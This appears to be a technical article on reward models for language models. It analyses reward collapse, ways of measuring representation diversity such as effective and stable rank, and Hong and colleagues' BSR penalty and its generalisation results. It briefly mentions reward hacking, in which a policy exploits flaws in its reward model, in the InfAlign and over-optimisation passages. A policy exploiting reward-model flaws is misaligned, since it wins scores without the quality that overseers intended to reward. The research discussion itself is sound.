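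Disagreement between raters weakens the argument most, because it brings information about the prompt back into the loss. As with soft labels, the margin then has a finite target of log(q/(1 − q)) when a fraction q of people prefer one response. Suppose 99% prefer any Wellington answer to any Auckland answer, and people split evenly between answers that name the same city. The best rewards are then 4.6, 4.6, 0 and 0. If 70% prefer each of four stories to the next one down, the rewards can be 2.54, 1.69, 0.85 and 0. Song and colleagues want both of these reward distributions, and the ordinary loss produces them.

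Reward collapse therefore requires the model to treat each ranking as certain. Most datasets don't have enough labels per pair to estimate q directly, but a network that cannot memorise individual pairs has to average over similar ones, which can recover some of the same information. Training for many epochs undoes this averaging as the model begins to fit each rater's particular choice.

### Evidence from later reward models

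There seem to be no independent replications of the original experiment, but recent research shows that trained reward models keep information about the prompt that the pairwise loss does not require. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses from each of five language models to each of 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. They scored the responses with three reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry loss, then tried to predict the average reward from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a standard text embedding.

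For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variance in average reward on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Some of this reflects differences between subjects, but the predictions also explained 19–34% of the variance within mathematics and 26–50% within coding. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may encourage the model to use a single scale, because this helps it generalise.

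These averages also carry information about quality. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and subtracted from each score the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the top 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest loss in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on pairs. If the averages were arbitrary constants, subtracting them should have made it easier to compare responses across prompts.

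This makes complete uniformity unlikely in ordinary reward models, but if rewards are unbounded, their average could vary between prompts while the gaps between responses stayed the same. Neither study tested reward collapse directly, which would require comparing the spread and shape of the reward distributions for open-ended and factual prompts.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are closer to such a test. Each answer is right or wrong, so the rewards should form two clusters, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlap substantially. The overlap could mean that closed-ended prompts receive a continuous range of rewards, or just that the reward model is bad at checking mathematics.

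Giving every prompt the same distribution can also be useful. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this deliberately after training the reward model. It replaces each reward with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If no two responses tie, the new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The paper measures win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new policy's response to the original policy's. Policies trained on the new rewards matched the win rates of the best existing methods and exceeded them on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper also reports less reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

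Win rate measures only which response is better, so it can improve even if the reward no longer reflects how much better. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt also depends only on their order. Identical reward distributions across prompts do more harm when a developer uses the scores to filter a dataset with many prompts, or needs the size of a difference to tell a factual error from a matter of taste.

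Other recent work uses "reward collapse" for different problems, so it isn't evidence for or against this result. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), the term means shrinking variation in the rewards a policy earns as it learns to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses it for reasoning models whose answers become very short and less accurate during training.

### Rewards can collapse without the hidden states

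Rewards can collapse while hidden states stay varied, because components of the hidden states at right angles to w don't affect the score. Rewards can also differ between prompts when all hidden states lie on the line through w. For example, the story responses can score 4, 3, 2 and 1 while the factual answers score 4, 4, 0 and 0.

Reward collapse can rule out the most extreme form of representation collapse, neural collapse, in which the model reduces all its inputs to one chosen point and one rejected point. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 need at least three different hidden states, so two points are not enough. With a single pair per prompt, both kinds of collapse can occur together, because two opposite points are enough to give every prompt the same two rewards.

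## How is the diversity of representations measured?

A model's rewards only weakly constrain its hidden states, so testing for collapse requires measuring the hidden states directly. A researcher runs N texts through the model and stacks the resulting hidden-state vectors as the rows of a matrix. Most measures start from the singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest. Each singular value measures how far the data extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the researcher first centres the vectors by subtracting their mean, σᵢ²/N is the variance along direction i, also known as the eigenvalue λᵢ.

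### Counting dimensions

The rank of a matrix of hidden states is the number of its singular values above zero. A direction with very little variation adds as much to the rank as one with a lot, so almost any set of hidden states has a high rank. Effective dimensionality is a more useful measure. Del Giudice (2020) describes it as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the data, which need not be a whole number.

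Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed one way to calculate it. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, which give an effective rank of about 1.76, while three equal values give an effective rank of 3. In an example from Roy and Vetterli, a 4 × 4 matrix describes four variables. As the correlation between neighbouring variables rises from 0 to 0.9, the effective rank falls from 4 to about 1.49, although the ordinary rank stays at 4. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number doesn't change the effective rank, so it can't be used to detect hidden states that only get longer.

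Stable rank divides the total variance by the variance in the top direction:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

The same two cases give 1.02 and 3. The table adds two other common measures and a longer list of singular values.

| Measure | Formula | 10, 1, 1 | Three equal values | 10 and a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp of the entropy of the shares of σᵢ | 1.76 | 3 | 89 |
| RankMe | exp of the entropy of the shares of λᵢ | 1.12 | 3 | 20 |
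| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 1.04 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 1.02 | 3 | 2 |

All four measures give 5 for five equal singular values. The data in the last column has far more dimensions than that by effective rank or RankMe, and fewer by participation ratio or stable rank. Squaring the singular values gives the large ones more weight, and stable rank depends most heavily on the largest. Some papers also call RankMe "effective rank". *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) does this, so its figures are not comparable with values from Roy and Vetterli's formula.

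The choice of measure matters for reward models because the gradient of the pairwise loss acts along a single direction, w. In the earlier example with 4,096 directions of variance 1, training raised the variance along w to 3.25 and left the other 4,095 at 1. Stable rank would fall from 4,096 to 1,261, which looks like a severe collapse, while effective rank would stay at about 4,096. Effective rank gives the better description here because no direction has lost variance.

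In *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang (2025) use stable rank to judge individual responses. They run a response through a frozen language model and compute the stable rank of its tokens' hidden states, treating a higher value as a sign of quality. With Qwen3-8B, this picked the preferred response in 84.04% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, without any training on preferences. They then used stable rank as the reward for training a policy, with the model that computes it kept frozen so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. But this measures variety within a response, whereas representation collapse concerns variety between responses. A reward model's hidden states could vary across the tokens of each response and still be identical at the last token of every response.

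Another measure is how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. Li and colleagues find that they roughly follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), where a larger α means that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α = 1 and a hundredth when α = 2. Unlike RankMe, α does not depend on the length of the hidden state, which helps when comparing models of different sizes. However, α may not reflect an unusually large first eigenvalue. If training multiplied only λ₁ by 100, the slope of a line fitted to hundreds of eigenvalues would barely change.

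### Angles and lengths

Average cosine similarity compares directions without computing a spectrum. For each pair of texts i and j, the cosine is

cos(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (|hᵢ||hⱼ|)

and the measure is its average over all pairs. A value near 1 means that the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. This can happen because they share a large common component. If every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and individual variation with a total variance of 1, the average cosine is about 0.9, even if the variation covers a thousand directions.

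Average cosine similarity also fails to detect collapse onto two opposite points, the arrangement that theory predicts. If half the hidden states are at v and half at −v, the cosines of 1 and −1 nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero, as it would be for vectors spread evenly in all directions. Averaging the squared cosines avoids this problem, giving 1 for the two points and about 0.001 for vectors spread evenly over a thousand directions.

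None of these measures captures differences in the length of the hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measure norm dispersion, the variance of the length |h| across inputs, and argue that too much of it makes reward models generalise poorly. Dispersion is independent of rank, because vectors of equal length can point in every direction and vectors along a single line can have very different lengths. In the idealised model with a penalty and one pair per response, the hidden states end as two opposite vectors of equal length, so high dispersion would be evidence against that form of collapse.

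Doubling every hidden state quadruples the variance of their lengths. Dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean removes this dependence on scale, and Papyan and colleagues use the same ratio to compare the lengths of class means in image classifiers. The measurement also depends on whether a researcher reads the vector before or after the model's final normalisation layer. A common type of normalisation gives every vector the same length before applying learned scaling factors to its entries, which can remove much of the variation in length.

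Representation distance, |h⁺ − h⁻|, measures how far apart the model places the two responses in a pair. A large distance doesn't show what separates them.

### Classes and recoverable information

To measure variability collapse, Papyan and colleagues compare the variation within classes to the variation between them. Their measure is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, C is the number of classes, Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and † denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that ignores directions with no variance. For equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, this simplifies to

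2s² / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|²

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two class means and s² is the variance within each class along the line between them.

With only two classes, the ratio ignores variance in every direction except along the line between the class means. If the means are 2 units apart and the hidden states within each class have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, the ratio is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if all the variance perpendicular to that line disappeared. A simpler ratio, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), would fall from 4,096 to 1, so a study of reward models should report it as well.

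The number of dimensions a representation uses also doesn't determine how much information it keeps. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines an "embedding loss", which measures the information lost when a model maps distinguishable responses to the same point. The paper splits a reward model's excess loss (its loss above the best achievable) into this embedding loss and the loss from fitting the preferences with a single score. The embedding loss is zero if every response has its own point, even if all the points lie on one line. If all responses share a point, the model can only predict a 50% preference for every pair, which raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.69 for a pair on which people split 80/20.

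Probes, the simple classifiers that Huo and colleagues trained on frozen hidden states, test whether a particular property survives. For correctness, a probe could have the form

P(response is correct) = σ(v · h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function and the probe learns v and b. A probe can recover a property from a direction with less than 0.1% of the variance, which a measure of rank would hardly register. It can therefore show that a narrow representation has kept something useful, or that a varied one has lost it. But it covers only the properties that someone thought to label, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

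A probe's success can also be misleading. A linear probe on 4,096 entries can fit almost any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 texts, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative. A second probe trained on shuffled labels gives a useful comparison. Even then, a probe for correctness might rely on length if correct answers in the dataset tend to be longer.

### A test for symmetry

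Rank can't distinguish a symmetric arrangement from a lopsided one. An obvious test is to centre the hidden states and compare the mean chosen vector with the negative of the mean rejected vector. Since the two match automatically when the centre is their own mean, as with NC2, the centre c has to come from other data, such as a separate set of pairs on different subjects. There appears to be no established test of this kind for reward models, so the following is a proposal:

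asymmetry = |μ⁺ + μ⁻ − 2c| / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|

The asymmetry is zero if the two means are mirror images around the centre c. For example, if the means lie at 6 and 4 on a line, the asymmetry is 0 when c = 5, but it is 3 when c = 2.

The means can mirror each other even if individual pairs don't, so the test must also include the pairs' midpoints. The total variance of the hidden states is the variance of the midpoints plus the average of |h⁺ − h⁻|²/4. If all the pairs have the same midpoint, the first term is zero. In the earlier example, with chosen responses at 5, 3 and 9 and rejected ones at 4, 1 and 2, the midpoints account for 33% of the total variance. This share is likely to be high in real models, because both responses in a pair concern the same prompt. If it fell during training, that would be evidence that the pairs were becoming more symmetric.

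The last part of the test measures how much of each pair's difference lies along w. Hong and colleagues write the margin as

margin = |w| · |h⁺ − h⁻| · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and the difference. They use this formula to explain why training makes the difference longer. It also gives the share of the squared difference along w, which is cos²ψ. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to 1 after training, so a pair with a margin of 3 and a distance of 10 would have a cosine of about 0.3 and a share of 9%. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have an average share of about 0.02%.

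This calculation has to use individual pairs, because averaging the differences first can inflate the share that lies along w. Suppose each of a thousand differences has a component of 0.1 along w and a component of 1 in its own perpendicular direction. Only 1% of each squared difference lies along w. If the differences are averaged first, the perpendicular components largely cancel and the share rises to 91%. Papyan and colleagues' test of self-duality compares the classifier's weights with the class means, so in a reward model it could indicate near-perfect alignment even if almost no individual difference is closely aligned with w.

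### Baselines, centring and position

A reward model can score low on a diversity measure even if preference training didn't lower the score, because, as Hong and colleagues note, the output hidden states of language models already have low effective rank before reward training. The proper baseline is the same measurement on the exact checkpoint the reward model started from. Using an earlier checkpoint could mix the effects of preference training with those of other stages, since Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, and increased during supervised fine-tuning.

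A fall in rank can look good or bad depending on the baseline. *Diff-eRank* (2024) subtracts the effective rank of a trained language model's token representations from that of an untrained one, and treats a larger drop as a sign of better-organised representations. Tang and Yang treat higher stable rank as better. Both results can be right, because *Diff-eRank* compares models while Tang and Yang compare responses within a model, but neither supports a general rule that low rank means damage.

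Centring the hidden states, which means subtracting their mean, can change the result as much as training does. Suppose the singular value of 10 in the first example comes entirely from a vector that all the hidden states share. Centring leaves two singular values of 1, so the effective rank rises from 1.76 to 2 and the stable rank from 1.02 to 2. The shared vector adds no variety, so the centred figure is the better test of collapse. Li and colleagues centre their data, but Hong and colleagues' formula for effective rank has no centring step.

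The measured diversity also depends on which token's hidden state is used. Reward models often compute the reward from the hidden state of the end-of-sequence token, as Lambert notes, so averaging over a response's tokens would measure a vector that the reward head never uses. But a pretrained model may use the end-of-sequence token mainly to mark a boundary, so its hidden state there could contain little about the preceding text. The backbone's representations would then show little diversity, and comparing the reward model with its backbone only at this token could hide a real loss of diversity at other tokens. Measuring both models at the last word of the response as well would reveal this loss.

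Representations in earlier layers can remain varied while those in the last layer, which determines the reward, become less diverse. If only the last layer has collapsed, earlier layers may still contain the information it lost. Li and colleagues saw the same phases of pretraining across the layers, which suggests that measuring the last layer is enough to track broad trends, at least in pretraining.

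### Sample size and variety

Measuring too few texts makes representations look narrower than they are. The centred hidden states of 100 texts can't have a rank above 99, however varied the model is. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the size of this bias for the participation ratio. When the model's entire hidden state is available, their approximation becomes

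1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/D

where D is the true participation ratio. Their full formula has an extra term for experiments that record only some of the units, as brain recordings do. If D is 500, measuring 200 texts gives an estimate of about 143 and measuring 10,000 gives 476.

Using the same number of texts for two models doesn't remove the bias, because small samples lower the estimate more for the model with more varied representations. Suppose the backbone has a participation ratio of 500 and the reward model has one of 30. With 50 texts, the estimates would be about 45 and 19, so a seventeenfold difference would look less than threefold. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that use the same text more than once, and correct it by averaging only over terms with different texts. On the activations of a large language model, their corrected estimate hardly changed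 with sample size. Li and colleagues, who used 15,000 text sequences, report that their trends were stable across sample counts, so changes over training may be more reliable than absolute values.

The rank depends on the variety of the sample as well as on the model. Ten thousand questions about school arithmetic would probably produce a lower rank than ten thousand questions on many subjects, even in the same model. If the rank differs between a model's training data and a separate benchmark, the cause may therefore be a difference in variety, the model's prior exposure to the training data, or both. In preference data, the two responses in a pair share a prompt, and differences between prompts may account for most of the variance. The overall rank could then stay high even if the model had stopped distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. Computing one rank for the midpoints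 of the pairs and another for the differences h⁺ − h⁻ separates variation between pairs from variation within them.

### What a claim of collapse needs

At a minimum, a study that claims representation collapse should report:

- the same measurements on the reward model and its starting checkpoint, using the same varied set of texts that neither model saw in training
- the full spectrum, or at least effective rank and stable rank together, with the formula for each
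- the layer and token, whether the vectors are centred, and whether they come from before or after the final normalisation
- the numbers of prompts and responses, with estimates at several sample sizes or a correction for bias
- separate results for midpoints and differences, including the share of each difference along w
- probes for several properties on both models, if the claim is that information has disappeared
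- results from more than one training run.

Any fine-tuning might make the hidden states less diverse, so a further control is needed to attribute the change to the pairwise loss. Researchers could train another copy of the same checkpoint on the same responses with a different objective, such as predicting the responses' text or an absolute quality rating. If diversity falls equally in both copies, the cause is more likely to be the data or fine-tuning in general than the pairwise loss.

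## Do trained reward models have low effective rank?

Trained reward models appear to have an effective rank of a few dozen, although their hidden states have thousands of entries. Pairwise training may not be the cause, because language models already have low effective rank before reward training. The main published figures come from Hong and colleagues, who measured two reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries. One was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone. The other also had a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which keeps the average reward in each training batch close to zero.

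They measured the effective rank on the models' training data and on RM-Bench, a benchmark that neither model was trained on. The training data was a set of synthetic preference pairs released by the developer Skywork.

| Reward model | Effective rank on training data | Effective rank on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 23.34 | 33.76 |
| Bradley–Terry with BSR | 33.45 | 33.59 |

The plain model and the BSR model have almost the same rank on RM-Bench, but on the plain model's own training data its rank is 30% lower than the BSR model's. Hong and colleagues interpret the difference between the plain model's ranks on the two datasets as a sign of overfitting.

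### Did preference training lower the rank?

Hong and colleagues did not measure the model before reward training, so we can't tell from these figures whether preference training lowered the rank. If the starting model had a rank of about 34 on both datasets, the plain model's rank fell on its training data and stayed about the same on the other dataset. If the starting rank was 100, both reward models lost most of their rank, and if it was 20, both gained some.

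The two datasets may differ in variety, but that can't fully explain the plain model's gap, because the BSR model shows almost no gap on the same datasets. Some difference between the models must contribute, though it need not be the penalty. Hong and colleagues trained the BSR model themselves but used a checkpoint that Skywork had published for the plain model, so the two may also differ in starting checkpoint, learning rate and number of passes over the data. A fair test would train both models with the same recipe except for the penalty. Hong and colleagues did this with smaller models, but reported no effective ranks for them.

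Their formula also omits centring, so a difference as large as the one in the table can arise even if the hidden states are equally varied in both datasets. For example, if the hidden states in each dataset vary equally in 40 directions around a shared vector, the uncentred effective rank is about 23 when that vector is 2.9 times as long as the typical deviation from it, and about 34 when it is 1.3 times as long.

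Memorisation is another possible cause. If the plain model had partly memorised its training pairs, their margins would be larger than those of new pairs, and their hidden states would be more spread out along w, the weights of the reward head. If that direction dominated, the effective rank would fall. Researchers could test this by removing the component along w from every hidden state and recalculating the rank.

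Directions with little variance can also carry information, so an effective rank of 23 doesn't mean that only 23 directions matter. Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in the hidden states of Pythia-1B, a small language model. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. Removing the top directions instead had little effect, so much of the useful information in that model was in the lower-variance directions.

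### New response styles hurt more than new prompts

Hong and colleagues' main experiments concern generalisation. They applied supervised fine-tuning on a chat dataset to Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion), then trained reward models from the results, repeating the reward training with four random seeds. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, replaced human judges in labelling the training pairs and providing the correct answers for the tests, so disagreement between people was not a factor.

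The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. For training, Hong and colleagues took 51,200 prompts and two random responses to each. They then tested the reward models in four situations:

- the same prompts, with the two responses left out of training
- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models
- the same prompts, with responses from four new models (Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B)
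- new prompts, with responses from the four new models.

The first test measures accuracy on pairs. The others use Kendall's τ to compare the reward model's ranking of four responses with ArmoRM's. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

The Bradley–Terry model based on Qwen2.5-3B had a τ of 0.705 on new prompts with familiar response models, but only 0.587 when the response models were also new. If there were no ties, it ordered 85.3% and 79.4% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 85.0%, so new prompts did not reduce accuracy, while new response models reduced it by about six percentage points. When only the response models were new, τ was 0.592, almost as low as when both were new.

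Hong and colleagues conclude that preference datasets need responses from many different models. They use the term "over-optimisation", which usually refers to a policy exploiting its reward model, to mean that the reward model keeps improving on familiar data while its performance on new data stalls or falls.

However, the new responses may be harder to rank. The original responses come from models as different as GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B, while the new ones all come from open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, whose answers could be closer in quality. Training another reward model on responses from the new models would show how much of the drop remains when the style is familiar.

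### Do the lengths of hidden states explain it?

Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to norm dispersion, the variation in the lengths of hidden states. Because the length of the reward head's weight vector w stays close to 1, training can increase the margin between the chosen and rejected responses only by moving their hidden states, h⁺ and h⁻, further apart or by turning the difference h⁺ − h⁻ towards w.

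The average distance |h⁺ − h⁻| and its spread both grew steadily over one epoch in the two 3-billion-parameter models, and some pairs ended up much further apart than the rest. After training, the lengths of the hidden states varied more in the plain models than in the BSR models. The range of lengths also shifted between familiar and new data in the plain models but stayed about the same with BSR.

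The growing distances agree with the idealised model described earlier, in which the two responses keep moving apart along w. But distance can grow without norm dispersion growing, since two vectors of equal length can be far apart. Hong and colleagues show the distance growing during training, but they compare norm dispersion only between finished models.

The lengths also vary little relative to their size. For Qwen2.5-3B the plotted lengths run from about 174 to 186, and for Llama-3.2-3B from about 91 to 93. The reward is |w| · |h| · cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between w and the hidden state. With the angle fixed, a 3% change in length changes a reward of 5 by only 0.15, so most of the differences in reward must come from the angle. Norm dispersion could still be a symptom of poor generalisation, but it is unlikely to produce extreme rewards directly.

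If the hidden states were taken after the model's final normalisation layer, their lengths would be expected to be this similar. The remaining differences in length would then mostly reflect which entries of each vector are large, which depends on the vector's direction.

Hong and colleagues also compared BSR with three other changes to the loss:

- A hinge loss stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a set limit.
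- A normalised loss divides the margin by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two rewards.
- A loss with separate targets adds terms that push every chosen response above zero and every rejected one below it.

The table gives Kendall's τ for Bradley–Terry on new prompts with familiar response models, and for every loss on new prompts with new response models.

| Test and loss | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
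|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts only: Bradley–Terry | 0.616 | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| Both new: Bradley–Terry | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Both new: hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Both new: normalised | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Both new: separate targets | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Both new: BSR | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

BSR had the best score for all four models, but the gains were small. The largest was 0.024 for Qwen 3B, equivalent to ordering about 1.2 percentage points more pairs correctly, and Qwen 1.5B gained almost nothing. BSR also raised Qwen 3B's τ when only the prompts were new, from 0.705 to 0.720, so it closed little of the gap between familiar and new response models.

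Hong and colleagues expected separate targets to increase norm dispersion, and they take the poor results as support for their hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that separate targets can teach the model to score a worse response above a better one. Each training pair contains two responses picked at random from four, so the chosen response to one prompt may be worse than the rejected response to another. Separate targets still push the chosen response's reward above zero and the rejected response's reward below it.

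The normalised loss doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Its normalised margin is largest, at √2, when the two rewards are equal and opposite, so the loss pushes every pair towards symmetry around zero. This loss had the lowest score for every model. It is the closest the study comes to testing forced symmetry, although it concerns the rewards and not the hidden states as a whole.

### What BSR penalises

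For a batch of B pairs, BSR adds the following term to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a strength λ:

penalty = r̄², where r̄ is the average of all 2B rewards in the batch

Its gradient with respect to any hidden state in the batch is

(r̄/B) · w

Every response therefore gets the same push, whatever its reward. But the May 2025 preprint by Hong and colleagues gives a gradient with the individual reward r in place of r̄, which would correspond to a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards.

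The difference matters because Hong and colleagues claim that BSR penalises outliers. Suppose a batch has two pairs, with rewards of 10 and −10 in one and 1 and −1 in the other. The average reward is zero, so BSR gives no penalty and no gradient, while the average squared reward is 50.5. If the rewards are 5 and 4 in both pairs, there are no outliers, but BSR gives a penalty of 20.25. A single extreme reward shifts the batch average slightly, but BSR then pushes all the rewards equally.

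Averaged over random batches, the penalty is

μ² + V/B

where μ is the average reward over the whole dataset and V is the variance between pairs of each pair's average reward. The margins don't appear in this expression, because raising one reward in a pair and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the pair's average unchanged. With the 128 pairs per batch and the λ of 0.001 that Hong and colleagues used for the smaller models, V has a weight of less than 0.00001. In practice, the penalty as defined mainly fixes the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free.

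The reward curves fit this reading. When Hong and colleagues trained policies against the Qwen 3B reward models, the reward rose from about 1 to 3 under the plain model and from about −0.75 to 1 under BSR. Rewards were much lower under BSR but rose by almost as much. If the experiments instead used the average squared reward, BSR would have penalised outliers. The code that accompanies the paper should show which version they used.

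Fixing the average reward at zero can still affect the hidden states, because the reward head has no constant term. The average reward equals w · h̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state, so bringing it to zero requires removing the part of h̄ that lies along w or changing w. This could raise an uncentred effective rank without making the hidden states more varied. But it would probably also raise the rank on RM-Bench, where the two 8-billion-parameter models have the same rank.

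BSR also makes the average chosen reward the negative of the average rejected reward whenever r̄ is zero. The loss with the best results therefore makes rewards more symmetric on average, though individual pairs can still have any midpoint. This counts against treating all symmetry as a sign of damage.

### Subtle differences and trained policies

On RM-Bench, a stronger penalty hardly changed how many pairs the 8-billion-parameter model ranked correctly, but it did change which ones. The benchmark divides its pairs by difficulty, and Hong and colleagues describe the hard pairs as those with subtle differences.

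| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork checkpoint) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Compared with λ = 0, the strongest penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because earlier research on RM-Bench found that hard accuracy best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model performs, while easy accuracy barely predicts it. The λ = 0 model again differs in recipe as well as penalty, but the trend is also clear among the three BSR models, which make a cleaner comparison.

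The plain model scores 47.8% on hard pairs. A model that couldn't tell the two responses apart would score about 50%, so this suggests that the plain model often detects a difference but prefers the worse response. For example, it might favour a response for its length or formatting when the other is better. Accuracy rose on hard pairs and fell on easy ones as λ increased, as would happen if the model relied less on such a cue.

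Effective rank did not capture this change. The final 8-billion-parameter experiments used the model with λ = 0.001. If the rank figures also come from that model, the two models had the same rank on RM-Bench but differed by 4.3 points on its hard pairs. *reWordBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in a larger Skywork reward model based on Gemma-2-27B, which reversed a preference when only a few words of the input changed. It did not measure rank, so it can't show whether narrow hidden states were responsible.

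Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies. In the first experiment, the policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model and the Qwen 3B models supplied the rewards. The training algorithm, RLOO, sampled two responses to each prompt and subtracted the other response's reward from each one's own. Any constant added to both rewards cancels, so BSR could only help by changing the difference between them.

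ArmoRM was again the gold standard. With the plain reward model, the policy's gold score stopped improving in the second half of training, while its learned reward kept rising. With BSR, the gold score continued to improve. Both policies made most of their gains in the first half, and the second half covered only about the top 15% of the normalised scale. The early gains with the plain model also came with a sudden jump in KL divergence, while the reward with BSR rose more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

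In the second experiment, they trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with the 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses and applies a correction to reduce the advantage of long answers.

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
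| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's headline figures are responses 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning and a win rate 7% higher than that of the plain reward model's policy. The 7% is a gain of only 0.61 percentage points, or about five more wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The reduction in length is much larger and suggests that the BSR reward model favoured long answers less, although here too the plain reward model is Skywork's checkpoint.

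### Why preference-trained policies can become more varied

Preference training does not always lower the effective rank of hidden states. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama-3.1, through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured RankMe, the version of effective rank based on eigenvalues, on the last-token hidden states of ordinary web text.

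RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. DPO trains on the same kind of preference pairs as a reward model, so training on these pairs doesn't by itself make representations narrower.

Li and colleagues explain the increase by comparing DPO with contrastive learning, a method that trains vision models to tell matching images from non-matching ones. Contrastive learning tends to make representations more varied, and the DPO loss has the same mathematical form with a single non-matching example. But the Bradley–Terry loss also has that form, so by the same argument, reward models' representations should become more varied too. The argument doesn't account for how each model computes its scores. Contrastive vision models usually compare whole vectors, so differences in many directions can affect the result, while a reward model's score depends on only one direction.

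DPO also acts on many directions, because a policy assigns probabilities to tokens. Let e(v) be the vector of output weights for token v. The gradient of the log-probability of token y at one position, with respect to the hidden state at that position, is

e(y) − Σ π(v) e(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and π(v) is the probability of token v. This gradient points in a different direction for each token, and it also depends on which alternatives the policy considers likely. A chosen response of 200 tokens therefore produces 200 different pushes. In a reward model, the same response produces one push on the final hidden state, always along w.

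A policy trained with DPO must also still generate text. DPO keeps the output layer that predicts the next token, and the policy could no longer make these predictions if it stopped distinguishing between contexts. A reward model with only a reward head doesn't directly need to keep the information at the last token that would help it continue the text.

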